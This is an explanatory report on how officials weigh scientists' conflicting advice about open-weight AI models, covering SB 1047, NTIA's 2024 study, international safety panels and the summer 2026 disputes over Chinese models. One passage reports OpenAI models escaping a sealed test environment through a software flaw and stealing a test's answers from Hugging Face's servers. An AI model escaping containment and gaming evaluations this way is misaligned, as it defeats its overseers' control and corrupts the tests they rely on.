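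Before asking who benefits from a claim, an official should therefore separate the parts outsiders can check from the parts that rest on judgement. Outsiders could check what Anthropic's researchers said GLM-5.3 can do, but the company's interest is still a reason to give less weight to their judgement of how much the release helped criminals.

### Stakes other than money

LeCun's complaint is partly about ideology. He told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes AI catastrophe very seriously. In November he added that the movement "basically owns Anthropic". Amodei denies being an effective altruist. Forlini notes that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

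Open Philanthropy was also one of LawZero's first donors. Bengio and Amodei therefore share some connections, so an official should count their warnings as somewhat less than two independent opinions. Hinton's warnings don't depend on those connections, and Bengio's began before LawZero existed.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun would each find it embarrassing to change his mind, because of his reputation. Hinton and Bengio are now famous for warning about AI as well as for helping to invent it, and LeCun is the best-known sceptic of such warnings. Bengio says that attachment to his life's work once pushed him towards discounting the risks.

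Even a small commitment can make people less willing to change their minds. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked students to judge the lengths of lines after hearing several others agree on a wrong answer. Students who had first written down and signed their own judgement went along with the error less than half as often as those who hadn't. Holding firm helped them because the others were wrong, but it would have hurt them if the others had been right. The three laureates have committed themselves much more publicly than those students did.

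Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued in 2016 that beliefs and reputations should not count as conflicts of interest, because everyone has them, nobody can remove them, and treating them like money makes it easier for people with shares to claim that their critics are just as compromised. (Bero also co-wrote the Cochrane review and the study of passive smoking, so much of the evidence on this subject comes from her research.) A committee choosing advisers can use this distinction. It can ask people with large shareholdings to testify as witnesses instead of voting on the recommendations. To handle differences in belief, it can appoint members who disagree about openness and have them write down, before they hear from one another, what evidence would change their minds.

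## California's SB 1047

In 2024 several of these scientists gave California officials opposite advice about Senate Bill 1047. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very large AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and take precautions. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, supported it. LeCun, Li and Ng opposed it, largely out of concern for open models. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Much of the scientists' advice was about the bill's wording, so anyone can check it against the final text.

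### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations costing more than $100 million. It also covered versions of such models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. As of June 2024, the most advanced models had been trained with roughly a tenth of 10²⁶ operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The bill would therefore not have covered any open model then in use.

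Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, publish a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent that. No developer could release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year.

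The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The bill also included something close to a test of marginal risk, which excluded a harm if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if the model had not materially contributed to the harm.

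The state's attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that is $10 million and then $30 million. A court could also award damages. A developer who followed the rules and took reasonable care would not be liable just because a disaster happened.

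### Shutdown and modified copies

The duty to be able to shut a model down was one of two parts of the bill that worried people who publish or use open weights, since nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that an amendment in early June exempted openly licensed models. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption hard to interpret. The Assembly committee then rewrote the definition of a shutdown. In the final text the duty covered training and any models or copies "controlled by a developer", so a company that had published its weights had no duty to shut down anyone else's copy.

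The critics' other worry was responsibility for modified copies, and here they had a stronger case. A developer had to take reasonable care that "derivatives" of its model would not cause critical harm, and its tests had to consider what others could do by fine-tuning the model or removing its safeguards. The committee doubted that anyone could vouch for a model after extensive fine-tuning by others. It cited leaked, possibly unreliable figures that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), whereas OpenAI said that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, one 65-millionth as many, were enough to start changing a model's behaviour.

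The bill's final wording left unclear how far this responsibility went. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap fine-tuning that Hinton expects criminals to do. But it also required developers' tests to cover fine-tuning of any size, so a court might have had to decide what the legislature meant.

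Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, so its developer would in practice have had to show that the model was acceptably safe without them. For a harmless model, this would have meant paying for testing and audits. A model that could help someone build a weapon would have been much harder to release openly within the law than to sell through an API. Opponents were right that the bill would burden open release more than API access at the highest levels of capability, and supporters intended this.

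### The amendments

Wiener amended the bill again in mid-August. Nathan Calvin worked for one of its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Most of them answered a specific objection:

| Objection | Change |
|---|---|
| A mistaken safety certificate could mean prison | Removed the penalty of perjury |
| Small teams that fine-tune open models would take on legal duties | Exempted anyone who spends less than $10 million on computing power for fine-tuning, a limit no agency could alter |
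| Nobody can give "reasonable assurance" about unforeseen harms | Required "reasonable care", a common standard in injury law |
| A new regulator would have too much power | Dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to an existing agency |

Six days later Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Anthropic had suggested some of the changes. Ng conceded that some revisions had made the bill "less bad" but still wanted a veto. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, thought the changes had reduced the harm to open-source developers but that complying would still burden them significantly.

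### Claims about the text

On 6 August Fortune published the most influential attack on the bill, Li's *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm ...* (2024). The next day Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, sent their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). Bengio replied to Li in Fortune a week after her article with *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). Ng had already criticised a draft of the bill in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, and he repeated his case against the amended version in TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024).

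| Claim about the bill | Made by | Compared with the final text |
|---|---|---|
| A "kill switch" would threaten programs that people download | Li | Wrong |
| The original developer is liable when others misuse a model | Li, Ng | Overstated, since it applied only to severe harms and to developers who had broken the rules |
| Bias and deepfakes are not covered | Li | Right |
| Developers must certify compliance under penalty of perjury | Ng | Right about a draft, but the August amendments removed it |
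| The shutdown duty covers only models the developer controls | Bengio | Right |
| There is no licensing and no strict liability | Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, Russell | Right |
| The bill relies on companies' self-assessment | Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, Russell | Incomplete, since it also required yearly outside audits |

The supporters described the bill's text more accurately. Li's error about the kill switch was the most serious, because her argument about open source and academic research depended on it. The committee had written in its analysis seven weeks earlier that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". In her defence, the committee's June wording was looser than the final version, because one item in its definition of shutdown was "a covered model". The bill also required companies that rent out computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer who was using enough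 computing power to train a covered model. This might have affected some users of open models, though few universities use that much.

Neither Li nor Hinton has special skill in reading statutes, and Lessig was the only lawyer among the letter's four signatories. A legislator's staff could have checked every row of the table.

### Claims about present models

The scientists were better qualified to describe what existing models could do. Bengio pointed out that people were using an open model on a massive scale to make child sexual abuse images, against its developer's terms, and that nobody could withdraw it. This example supports his point that open release is irreversible. But the bill would not have stopped this misuse, because it covered no existing model and its list of critical harms did not include such images.

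On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, joined by Hinton, told Newsom that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. They knew the subject firsthand, and some worked for companies that opposed the bill, such as OpenAI, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Their statement therefore deserves more weight than a similar one from a company that would gain from the law.

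Ng replied, in effect, that researchers disagree about how to protect models, so a developer couldn't know what a jury would later call reasonable. His premise was correct, since Bengio himself says nobody knows how to make powerful AI safe. Lawyers are the ones to ask whether a court can apply a reasonable-care standard when experts disagree.

Ng mainly argued that governments should regulate uses of AI and not the general technology, as they regulate blenders and not electric motors. This is mostly a policy judgement, but it also assumes that a developer can't usefully test for danger before anyone has chosen a use, and the employees disputed that.

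### Forecasts

The professors wrote that rejecting the bill would be a mistake that would become "even more evident within a year", and saw "a real possibility" of catastrophic risks within years. The first prediction has a deadline but doesn't define "evident", and almost no outcome could disprove the second. LeCun warned that without open-source AI, "AI start-ups will just die" (The Nation, 2024). Li expected the bill to be a "death knell" for academic AI. Because of the veto, nobody can test LeCun's or Li's prediction.

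The day after Hinton backed the employees' letter, LeCun wrote that many supporters had a "distorted view" because they were inexperienced and overestimated both their employer's lead and its ability to make fast progress, VentureBeat reports. He has a good case about the lead, since open models closely follow closed ones. He was wrong about the speed, which most forecasters underestimated too. The employees' forecast has also come only partly true, because they warned of attacks on critical infrastructure, which are harder to carry out than the simulated attacks that GLM-5.3 has managed.

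### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, criticised the bill for singling out models by cost and computing power. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and noted that he had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous 30 days.

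Newsom's veto message named no scientist and did not mention open models. Some of it resembles Ng's argument about regulating uses, and Li had also called the threshold arbitrary. But Li feared that the bill would one day reach university models, whereas Newsom feared that it would miss small ones. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the bill was criticized both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that the governor's office had not raised these points while legislators could still change the bill.

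Newsom was right that the bill's requirements did not depend on where a system was used. His statement that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" is misleading, because those standards concerned mass casualties and similar disasters. A developer would have tested a covered model once for those dangers, no matter how many people later used it to summarise emails.

### The working group and SB 53

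On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of researchers to propose new safeguards. Fortune (2024) reports that Li would lead it and that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Her co-leaders were Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. No comparably famous supporter of the bill helped lead the group.

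In its final report, published in June 2025, the group recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders evaluate models, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also found "concerning capability jumps across threat categories" in AI companies' own reporting, a finding that Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted in support of his next bill. A group that Li helped to lead had thus moved some way towards Hinton and Bengio's view of the danger, relying on test results that did not exist when she wrote her article.

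Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required large developers to publish their safety plans and protected employees who report serious dangers. *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* notes that the bill didn't make developers liable for harm done with their models and was designed not to burden people who use or fine-tune open ones. The bill also didn't require developers to be able to shut down their models. The Senate had passed it 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

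SB 53 still uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although such thresholds were Newsom's first objection to SB 1047. Either he changed his mind about them or they had mattered less to him than the duties Wiener had since dropped. The second explanation seems more likely, because a crude threshold does less damage in a law that mainly requires disclosure.

### What fame contributed

Both sides used the scientists' reputations. When the Assembly passed the bill, Senator Scott Wiener's office described Hinton and Bengio, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, as the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto it. In *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, an article that favours the bill, Lovely writes that their letter prominently cited Li's op-ed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also cited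 the op-ed and called Li "one of the top AI thinkers globally". Even if that is true, it is no reason to trust Li's reading of a shutdown clause. Lovely adds that neither Fortune nor the politicians mentioned Li's company. Fortune did disclose that Wiener's office had helped to arrange Bengio's reply.

The votes provide little evidence that famous supporters persuaded legislators. The Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 before the August letters, and the Assembly passed the amended bill 49 to 15 after them. The narrower margin doesn't show that Li, Ng and LeCun were more persuasive either, because the chambers were different and companies were lobbying hard by then. One supporter's account in Astral Codex Ten traces part of the bill's origin to a woman who explained AI risk to a state senator in person.

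Specific objections had a more visible effect. The Chamber of Commerce pointed out that an early draft asked developers to vouch for a model before they had trained it, and the committee removed that provision and quoted the complaint in its analysis. The Chamber had an obvious interest in weakening the bill, but anyone could see the contradiction by reading the draft. Amendments also satisfied Anthropic, but in a letter of 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements and still found "substantial problems" with the bill's design.

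Newsom may have had reasons beyond those he argued in his veto message, such as the industry's importance to the state, which he mentioned only in passing. He had heard from Turing Award winners on both sides, so he could have cited an eminent scientist whether he signed or vetoed the bill. His choice of Li to lead the group suggests that her reputation mattered to him, but he could have chosen many other critics, and the record doesn't show whether her arguments changed his mind.

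## Official reports that recorded the disagreement

Governor Newsom chose which scientists would advise him. Other officials have asked for a written account of what experts know about open models and where they disagree. The US Commerce Department published one in July 2024. The *International AI Safety Report*, written for the governments that attended Britain's 2023 AI summit, has discussed open models since January 2025. Its chair, Bengio, is a party to the dispute.

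### How the Commerce Department took evidence

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Secretary to consult the public about powerful models with downloadable weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's agency for telecoms and internet policy, ran the consultation. It asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events.

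*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024) quotes commenters by name in its endnotes, including Google, Hugging Face and the Future of Life Institute, so readers can see whose interests lie behind a claim. NTIA based its conclusion on the state of the evidence and not on the number of comments on each side, which would have favoured whoever organised the bigger campaign.

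Commenters generally agreed that NTIA should judge open models by their marginal risk. NTIA turned that idea into a test, which it applied to benefits as well. A risk counts only if:

1. it is greater with open weights than with closed ones;
2. it is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models;
3. future open models would add it to what published ones already make possible.

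In NTIA's comparison, the ability to write phishing emails doesn't count against a new open model if closed models or last year's open models write them just as well. NTIA included models that were already published because no law can recall them. Comparing new models with published ones can hide a series of small increases in risk, but NTIA guarded against the worst misreading by adding that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another one.

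The study's scope was a weakness. The executive order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, but the eight-billion version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 70-billion version of Llama 2 on several benchmarks. Many image models that people use to make sexual pictures of others were also too small to be covered.

### Neither a ban nor a promise

NTIA concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be. Nearly all the research concerned models that were already public, so it showed little about future models. NTIA acknowledged that proof of danger might therefore arrive only after a dangerous model had been released.

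NTIA opposed early restrictions because a ban would stop researchers from gathering the missing evidence. It added that a ban would hinder safety research and achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Someone who fears irreversible harm could instead see the lack of evidence as a reason to restrict early. Some commenters thought the First Amendment might protect the publication of weights as speech. NTIA also rejected a hands-off policy because it would have left the government less able to understand new risks or prepare for them.

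These reasons don't settle who should bear the burden of proof. NTIA wrote that restrictions "should require significant evidence of risk", and that the government should consider them only once marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits. Someone who gives more weight to irreversible harm could accept all of NTIA's findings and still set a lower threshold for restrictions.

The headline of NTIA's press release, "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", covered only half of the conclusion.

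### A plan for watching

NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. It recommended measuring the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open one. Tests of the best closed models would then give officials warning of what open models could soon do.

An appendix shows how this might work for weapons. It crosses the training a person would need to build a weapon with AI's help against how hard the materials are to get. Each cell lists the responses an agency could consider:

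| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
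| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

"Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models of a certain class. "Materials" means restricting what people can buy, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on adapting closed models through an API.

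NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration, but it is useful because it breaks the disagreement about openness into two questions that specialists can investigate. It also shows that a government can sometimes avoid restricting models by regulating suppliers. For a model that can guide someone with a master's degree, the grid's entry for what to restrict changes from "models or materials" to "nothing" when the rules on suppliers go from light to heavy.

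The grid treats "can make the weapon" as a yes-or-no matter, but the evidence needed to apply it may come as success rates, such as the 5.2 and 6.6 per cent in the Active Site trial. An agency would have to decide what rate counts as "can", and NTIA did not suggest one.

### What the next administration kept

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. That July, his administration's *America's AI Action Plan* encouraged open models, left release decisions essentially to developers, and asked NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt the models. This approach is close to the option of promoting openness that NTIA had considered and declined a year earlier.

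The new administration kept part of the monitoring. NTIA had expected the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models, and the institute continued to do so after it was renamed CAISI. In July 2026, CAISI estimated how far GLM-5.2 trailed closed models, which is a measure of how much time remains to prepare before open models catch up. But NTIA had set no thresholds, so its successors could measure the gap but had no commitment about what to do when it shrank. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them.

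NTIA wrote in 2024 that no current model, open or closed, helped with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more than the internet did. During 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because, as Bengio and colleagues report, their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. NTIA may have been right about the models available in 2024, but anyone quoting its finding a year later needed to check it again.

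### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the report after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. He leads a team of writers from universities and research groups and has final responsibility for the text. The British government and Bengio's institute in Montreal jointly provide the secretariat.

For the January 2025 edition, 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated one member of a separate advisory panel. Some nominees were academics, others were civil servants, and Japan's worked for Sony. Their job is to advise Bengio and promote the findings at home. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, described himself as a conduit to his country's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025).

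The nominees, senior advisers, companies and campaign groups comment on drafts, and the writers decide which comments to accept. This protects the text from governments that dislike a finding, but gives the chair and writers more power than they would have if the panel voted.

The United States nominated a Commerce Department official in 2025. The February 2026 edition lists 29 countries, all of the earlier 30 except the United States.

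### How the report handles dissent

In a notice on the rules, the UK government (2024) says the report's writers should explain where and why experts disagree and present the debate objectively. They should try to reach consensus, but the report can note any remaining dissenting views. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the process should be open except where confidentiality or security classification prevents it.

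The interim report of May 2024 followed these rules fairly closely. In his foreword to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) promised to treat disagreement with "intellectual honesty". Some contributors expected AI progress to slow, and others thought extremely rapid progress possible. techUK's *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report* notes that the report attributes disagreements about risk to different expectations about what society will do to limit the dangers and how well it will work. That explanation is useful to officials because it identifies which assumption to examine.

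The interim report also had a page headed "Differing views", where a panel member objected that the report's language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this might reduce its influence on policymakers. The objection was about tone, so it doesn't help anyone decide about open models.

Neither later edition has a page like that. In the January 2025 edition, the contributors write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" but do not say who disagrees about what. A reader can't tell whether one or 40 of the 96 contributors share LeCun's view of the risks.

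### A consensus about method

The January 2025 edition added a section on open-weight models. It reported a "high-level consensus" that the risks of greater openness should be judged in terms of marginal risk. People who agree on how to measure the risk can still disagree completely about its size.

NTIA had adopted the same method six months earlier, but the two endorsements are not independent. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and others had set out the method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Bommasani and colleagues sent comments to NTIA, and Bommasani and Kapoor then helped write the January 2025 edition, on which Narayanan was a senior adviser.

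In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues credit open models with significant benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources. They also warn that open models can't be recalled once released, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that their use is harder to monitor. They don't recommend a policy on release. Bengio explains in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that governments had asked for a report without recommendations.

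### Does the chair's view colour the result?

Bengio had warned against the open release of powerful AI before Britain appointed him to chair the report, so defenders of openness have good reason to check it for bias.

The contributors include people who disagree with him. Narayanan, who thought the alarm about open models was overdone, has been a senior adviser to all three editions. Meta reviewed the January 2025 edition while LeCun worked there, and Hugging Face and Mozilla reviewed both full editions. But Hinton has been a senior adviser since 2025, and LeCun, Ng and Li aren't on any of the three contributor lists, which don't show whether they were invited.

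The text on open models reads differently from Bengio's own statements because it adopts a method that defenders of openness had developed. An official can give that choice more weight because it runs against the chair's known leaning. The warnings about recall and safeguards match Bengio's views, but LeCun doesn't dispute those facts.

Bias is more likely in the choice of subjects. The January 2025 edition had a section on market concentration, the danger LeCun and Narayanan cite most often when they argue for open models. The February 2026 edition has no such section, because Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They say they did so after extensive consultation and to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel. Governments had also asked from the start for a report on safety. Still, an official who reads only the latest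 edition will read more about the dangers of release than about the dangers of restriction.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. At least four other members have contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*.

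The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* presented the panel's first findings in July 2026. It calls open-source AI "a critical pillar" of modern technology, and says that poorer countries can adapt open models for farming and medicine and that the producer can't cut users off. In a table comparing how well developers can prevent misuse, the entry is "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones. The entry for closed models doesn't support the common framing of the choice as one between risky open models and safe closed ones.

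The panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* for its warning that open models are hard to control. Because of that citation, and because some of the same people worked on both reports, an official should count the two as little more than one source on this point.

The panel describes both the benefits and the dangers but doesn't mention that leading scientists disagree about the balance. According to a disclaimer, the report represents "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. The panel also lists subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. The list omits the marginal risk of open weights but partly covers its two components, AI's usefulness to attackers and the effect of governance rules.

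### The climate panel's scale

According to the UK government, the principles of the *International AI Safety Report* drew on those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). However, the AI reports did not adopt the IPCC's best-known tool, its standard language for uncertainty.

IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how far the experts agree (low, medium or high). If they can also give a probability, they use fixed terms such as "likely" for at least 66 per cent, "very likely" for at least 90 per cent, and "exceptionally unlikely" for no more than 1 per cent. Confidence and probability are separate, since someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads.

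Applied to open models, the confidence scale might give ratings like these, which are only illustrative:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall published weights | Robust | High | Very high |
| The best open models trail closed ones by less than a year | Robust | High | High |
| Current open models make some cyberattacks easier | Medium | Medium | Medium |
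| Open models make a human-caused epidemic more likely | Limited | Low | Low |
| The benefits of openness outweigh the risks | Depends on values | Depends on values | No rating |

Such a table would quickly show a legislator which claims to build a law on. Bengio and colleagues mostly use ordinary words instead. They call it "plausible" that AI progress will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. This covers nearly every possibility without ranking them. They added scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to the 2026 edition.

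The IPCC's probability terms would not suit the rare disasters at the centre of this dispute. The biosecurity specialists put the risk of a large epidemic at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched top virologists. On the IPCC's scale, that risk would go from "exceptionally unlikely" to "extremely unlikely", and few readers would guess that it had risen fivefold. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people took "very likely" to mean much less than the IPCC's minimum of 90 per cent, and that they understood the terms better when the numbers appeared beside the words. For small risks, the AI panels should print the numbers.

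### Hidden minorities

Critics of expert panels say that seeking consensus hides minority views, including some that turn out to be right. They can point to the IPCC's 2007 report, which projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s but left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because its authors could not agree on how to estimate it. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that this drew attention away from the worst outcomes. The IPCC included more of the effect in 2013, and its upper figure rose to 98 centimetres by 2100.

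The authors disclosed the omission, so a careful reader could have found it. But policymakers tend to remember the range and forget the note beneath it. An estimate about open models could similarly mislead in either direction by leaving out a rare catastrophe or a gradual loss of competition that nobody knows how to measure.

Panels can reasonably argue that recording every objection would leave officials where they started, with opinions they couldn't rank. IPCC authors must describe competing views that have significant scientific support, and a government that disagrees with a report can ask to have its view recorded. A panel on AI could do the same and also report how many members hold each view and what evidence would change their minds.

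*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from Oxford made before the UN panel existed, recommended including notes of dissenting opinions in reports. It would also have let an advisory council amend the wording by a two-thirds majority, to encourage political support. The notes would help officials, but the amendments could harm the report, because countries whose companies publish open models and countries whose companies sell closed ones would each have a reason to gather votes to change the wording on openness.

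### Arriving late

AI panels also struggle to keep up with the field. Writing of the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* ended on 5 December 2024. Within weeks OpenAI announced results from its o3 model, and Bengio (2025) had to add a note at the front saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a reasoning test that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. The next full edition appeared 14 months after the writing ended.

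Open models follow closed ones so closely that a dangerous ability can appear in a closed model and then in an open one between two yearly editions. Anthropic announced Mythos two months after the February 2026 edition came out, and the open model GLM-5.3 had followed by September.

Bengio's team responded by publishing shorter updates between editions, the second in November 2025. These updates can correct facts quickly, but they leave less time for the outside review that makes the full report worth trusting. A yearly report can still be useful if it focuses on what changes slowly, such as why weights can't be recalled, and leaves the latest scores to bodies like CAISI that test models as they appear.

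The United Nations (2026) expects the UN panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel also plans thematic briefs between its reports, on subjects such as the environment, child safety and governance instruments. Open models are not among the subjects named so far, though the panel says it may add others.

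## Summer 2026 and the proposal to restrict Chinese open models

Expert panels take a year or more to report, but in July 2026 officials in Washington had to respond to a new Chinese open model within weeks. Hundreds of companies lobbied them in one open letter and more than a thousand AI researchers and engineers signed another, while prominent AI scientists disagreed about openness as much as before.

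### From Kimi K3 to the House report

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, opened its Kimi K3 model to users on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, the model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable American models. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling it from Fable 5, a closed Anthropic model. Moonshot denied this, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert said that Fable 5 had probably come out too late to make a difference.

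On 20 July Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models. Officials also discussed declaring a national emergency to restrict transactions involving them. They objected specifically to Chinese models, and the administration supported open models from American companies.

The same week, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software during an internal test and escaped their sealed environment. They then moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with an internet connection and stole the answers to the test from Hugging Face's servers.

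The industry responded to the reported ban with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models but did not mention China.

On 27 July Dario Amodei published Anthropic's answer, and Nvidia announced an alliance of dozens of companies to build open tools for defending networks. The next day 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research.

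In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It tested the model's hacking abilities before publishing the weights, and at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic published its critical report on GLM-5.3 on 29 September, and Lambert replied a week later.

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open models because the models are cheap and work well. According to The Record, the chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

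American companies could therefore still use Chinese models in November, and the chairs were asking for much less than the ban officials had discussed in July. Their recommendations are not binding unless Congress or the administration acts on them.

### Who signed, and what they stood to gain

The industry letter had 179 signatories at first and 235 by early August. Most had a commercial reason to sign:

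| Signatory | Letter | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD | Industry letter | Companies that run their own models need chips |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Industry letter | They rent out the computers that run open models |
| Hugging Face, Mistral | Industry letter | Their businesses depend on open models |
| DoorDash, Coinbase | Industry letter | Cheaper models for their own products |
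| Google, OpenAI | Industry letter, late | Little directly, since both sell closed models, though both also publish some open ones |
| 1,324 employees | *Pacing the Frontier* | A slower race, which could delay their employers' products or protect their lead |

Google and OpenAI held back at first and signed over the following weekend, when not signing had become conspicuous. Their signatures seem to go against their interest, which would make them better evidence than Nvidia's, but they may also reflect pressure to join. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes how Anthropic, the last leading laboratory to refuse, came under attack. Its refusal matched its commercial interest.

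The 235 signatories of the industry letter are organisations, so the count doesn't show how many of their scientists agreed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, days after OpenAI signed the industry letter. The two positions are compatible because *Pacing the Frontier* is about the speed of AI research, not publishing weights. Amodei also signed the employees' letter. An official who weighed the 235 organisations against the 1,324 employees would be comparing positions on different issues.

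The employees' letter does bear on one premise of the dispute, LeCun's expectation that language models will level off. More than a thousand people who work at the companies building these models were worried enough about the speed of progress to ask for a way to slow down. They could be overestimating their own progress, as LeCun said of the employees who supported SB 1047, but they see unreleased models that outsiders don't.

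### What Amodei asked for

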